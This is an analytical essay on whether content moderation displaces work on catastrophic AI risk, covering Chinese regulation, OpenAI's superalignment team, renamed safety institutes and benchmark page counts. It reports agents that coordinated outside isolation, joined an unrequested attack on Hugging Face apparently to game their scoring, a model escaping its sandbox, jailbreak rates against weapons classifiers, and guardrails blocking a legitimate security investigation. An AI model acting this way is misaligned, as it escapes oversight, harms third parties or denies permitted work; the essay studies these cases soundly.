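Commercial developers began to do more about catastrophic risk during 2026. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The October issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* cover a new safety department at ByteDance and limits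 on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. No content rule prevented these steps, which the companies took while the CAC was running one of its largest content campaigns.

### Could the content regulator test for weapons?

China already has a regulator that can block a chatbot's launch, so it could arguably require tests for catastrophic risk with little new machinery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops this case. Chinese emergency planning has four phases: prevent, warn, respond and recover. Zhang and colleagues argue that Western-style safety frameworks fit the first two, because developers test a model before release and plan their precautions in advance.

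In a post about *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a co-author argues that if the government can make companies test their models against 31 content risks, it can also make them write safety frameworks and test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The co-author also thinks the government has a motive to do so, since a global catastrophe would harm China's rulers along with everyone else, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.

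This argument is convincing about legal power but less so about skill. An examiner tests political content by asking a question and judging whether the answer breaks a rule. Testing for biological weapons risk requires specialists to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, and they may also have to compare how far people get with and without its help. An examiner who can recognise a subversive leaflet may not know whether a laboratory step would work.

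With little effort, the CAC could at least add weapons questions to the bank of 500 questions that a model must refuse. But plainly worded questions wouldn't catch a model that helps when the request is disguised. The filing system also doesn't cover weights released only to users abroad.

Officials also have different incentives for the two kinds of test, because a forbidden political answer can embarrass a provincial regulator within hours, while a missing weapons test may never have visible consequences. A recent emergency standard for AI reflects this difference. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, it covers content, data and cyber incidents but not frontier risks, although officials could later use its reporting channels for those.

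China's content system has given the government tools it could reuse for catastrophic risk, but it has mostly not yet decided to do so. Crowding out is most plausible inside companies. A compliance manager with one month before launch will work on the tests the product must pass to launch. But nobody has shown that the manager would otherwise have tested whether the model could help someone build weapons.

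### People, words and scores in China

Public data don't show how Chinese developers divide safety staff or computing power between content and catastrophic risk. The same experts often work on both. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that two contributors to the content standard had also co-authored a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of a new AI safety standards group in 2026 and called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". One of his vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This overlap could mean that content work takes up experts' time, or that experts on catastrophic risk now help write standards.

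Chinese research on catastrophic risk has grown despite the content rules. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety over six months, many of them from 11 research groups.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Because the CAC is responsible for *anquan*, it could take up loss of control without a new mandate. But the word's breadth also leaves foreigners unsure what a Chinese promise of *anquan* covers. China Media Project gives the example of a set of sample test questions that treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. A key body in the drafting of the content standard helped write the questions.

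A filing certificate shows that a model met the content standard, but not whether it can plan a cyberattack or evade its operators. Other organisations measure some of these capabilities. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks 15 developers on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In July 2025, CAICT, a state research academy, rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as medium risk. But *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so customers often can't tell which models did badly.

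### What Western safety teams lost

OpenAI made the best-known Western promise of resources for work on catastrophic risk. In July 2023, it set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI was growing quickly. If it used ten times as much computing power over those four years as it had secured by July 2023, the team would get 2% of the total.

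The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and had never given it the promised 20%. Later that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told the magazine that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 remained.

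Leike blamed products for his shortage of computing power, and he didn't suggest that content work had contributed. He listed the social impact of AI alongside security and alignment among the subjects that deserved more of OpenAI's effort. In his view, products were taking priority over both kinds of safety work.

However, part of what OpenAI spent on products was probably content work, because harmlessness training makes a chatbot fit to sell. Content work could be getting resources because it has commercial value, or it could equally be funded from the product budget without taking anything from the catastrophic-risk team. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without a breakdown of OpenAI's spending.

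Large trust and safety headcounts don't show whether content work crowds out work on catastrophic risk. Meta said in 2021 that 40,000 people worked on safety and security at the company, far more than have ever worked on AI catastrophe anywhere. But most of that work was checking posts or supporting the people who did. A reviewer who judges whether a comment is harassment can't easily switch to studying whether a model conceals its abilities. Engineers and computing power are much easier to reassign, so content work is more likely to crowd out catastrophic risk work when both need them.

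Few figures separate content work from work on catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute surveyed the companies about their safety teams, among other things, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Even a full set of headcounts would show only how companies divide their staff today, not what they would do with fewer content rules.

### What Western law asks of managers

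Western law pushes compliance departments toward catastrophic risk, whereas Chinese law pushes them toward content. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful models names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Neither requires companies to test a model's political answers before launch.

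The US procurement rules on "woke AI" call for vendors to provide evidence about political bias. A team that prepares paired political questions for a federal agency may have less time for other tests. The amount of work is probably small for a company the size of Google, but it could matter more for a small vendor.

Lawsuits may take up more of senior managers' time. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. These cases concern what a model says to a user, and they can immediately lose a company money and public trust. They probably draw attention away from rarer dangers, though public data don't show how much. That attention is justified, because the cases concern people who have died.

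Companies have cited competition with other developers, rather than content work, as the reason for weakening their catastrophic-risk commitments. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped promises to pause development on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This competition would remain even if they all stopped moderating content.

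### Why two institutes dropped the word "safety"

In the West, the third channel has the clearest evidence. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change.

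The United States followed in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Three months earlier, Wired had reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners removed references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked the partners to help reduce "ideological bias".

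Lutnick's words are direct evidence that disputes over content harmed the reputation of "safety". The administration renamed a government body concerned mainly with security risks partly because officials associated the word with restrictions on speech. It also opposed much AI regulation for economic reasons, so it might have renamed the institute even without those disputes.

Work on catastrophic risk largely continued after the American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their names. CAISI's new instructions gave priority to cyber, biological and chemical risks. In July 2025, Britain's institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which includes keeping advanced AI under human control. Because Britain's institute had already concentrated on dangerous capabilities, it probably had little work on bias to give up. The change is therefore a poor test of whether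 reducing content work leads to more work on catastrophic risk.

CAISI also gained a content task. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told it to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models that September, it reported how often they repeated party narratives as well as how easily attackers could misuse them. It was now measuring political content, although it had supposedly moved away from the politics of speech. Its later work has also included capabilities, and in July 2026 it judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release (CAISI, 2026).

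### Does one risk distract the public from another?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic threat, some described immediate problems such as bias, and others described its benefits. Participants then rated how much various risks worried them.

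Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more. This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The crowding-out claim is the reverse, that attention to content distracts from catastrophic risk. Their result makes this less likely too, but doesn't rule it out, because people might absorb a second worry more easily when it is dramatic than when it is another report of a chatbot being rude.

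The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people read a headline, when they didn't have to give up one concern to express another. A parliamentary committee with ten hearings a year has to choose among topics, as does an editor with one front page. Crowding out could therefore occur among lawmakers and journalists even if ordinary readers can worry about several risks at once.

### From harmless answers to weapons filters

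The case that content work and work on catastrophic risk complement each other is strongest where a user asks a model for something dangerous. Anthropic first used a written constitution in harmlessness training, then adapted the idea for its weapons classifiers. When its researchers tested a version of Claude with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around its restrictions, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

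The developers of the weapons classifiers built on earlier research on harmlessness and would probably have taken longer without it. But the classifiers also needed their own rules, examples and expert testers, so time spent on hate speech doesn't necessarily improve protection against nerve gas.

The methods carry over less well to loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own conduct. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that a quarter's results from its monitoring platform showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This could be because refusal methods help prevent misuse but do little to prevent loss of control. It could also be a sign of crowding out, if developers put their effort where the methods already worked. The trend alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

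Refusals can hinder defence against cyberattacks. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company tried to investigate using leading American models. Their guardrails blocked its requests, according to Axios, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Developers build such guardrails to prevent cyberattacks, so this was a case of a security measure blocking too much, rather than political moderation displacing security work.

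### What refusal scores miss

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, so the attack was not a failure to refuse a user. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

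A refusal benchmark would have missed this, because it measures whether a model declines harmful requests. The agents had a legitimate task, and refusing it would have been wrong, since OpenAI wanted to know how well they could hack. They failed by going beyond the test. Detecting that kind of failure requires watching what a model does over many steps, including steps nobody requested.

The next known case involved a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Standard reports that the model got around its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, during testing at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. In the tests by Quelle and colleagues the month before, it had refused or weakened most factual claims critical of China. Strict content controls evidently don't guarantee that a model will stay within the limits set on its actions.

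Harmlessness training might still help a little, because a model that has learned to avoid hurting people may carry some of that caution into its actions as an agent. But the incidents show that developers can't assume it will.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable in general. A company can therefore report a better "safety" score without any extra safety work, and a manager who relies on that score may see no need for more safety work.

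Leading Western developers use refusals but also test for dangerous capabilities and deception. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for assessing risks. But its reviewers called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", and objected that methods for spotting bad behaviour don't by themselves prevent it.

### Counting pages in a safety report

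A simple way to look for crowding out is to measure how much of a safety document covers each subject. The institute's index is a convenient example because its contents page is clearly divided. The evidence and grading sheets cover 37 indicators in 83 pages.

| Subject | Pages | Share of pages | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 16 | 19% | 9 |
| Risk assessment | 14 | 17% | 6 |
| Safety frameworks | 17 | 20% | 4 |
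| Existential safety | 11 | 13% | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 10 | 12% | 4 |
| Information sharing | 15 | 18% | 10 |

The three subjects closest to catastrophic risk (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety) take up 42 pages, or about half of the document. Current harms take up less than a fifth, and only four of their nine indicators are benchmarks of how models behave. Content work clearly hasn't crowded out catastrophic risk here, which is unsurprising because the organisation behind the document was founded to reduce large-scale risks.

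A developer's system card, the report it publishes about a new model, reflects the work more closely, but its page counts are also a poor measure of effort. Software can run thousands of refusal tests in an afternoon, and the results can fill 20 pages with charts. A trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work can take months but fill only two pages, especially if the developer withholds details that would help an attacker. Some tests also count as both content work and catastrophic-risk work, such as checking whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent.

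Above all, a count can't show what the developer would have done with less content work. Staff hours and computing time for each kind of work, recorded before and after a company loosened its content rules, would be much better evidence. Meta is a possible case for this comparison, because in January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech. It has since published a more detailed framework for catastrophic risk, but new legal deadlines in California and Europe could explain that just as well as any staff freed from moderation.
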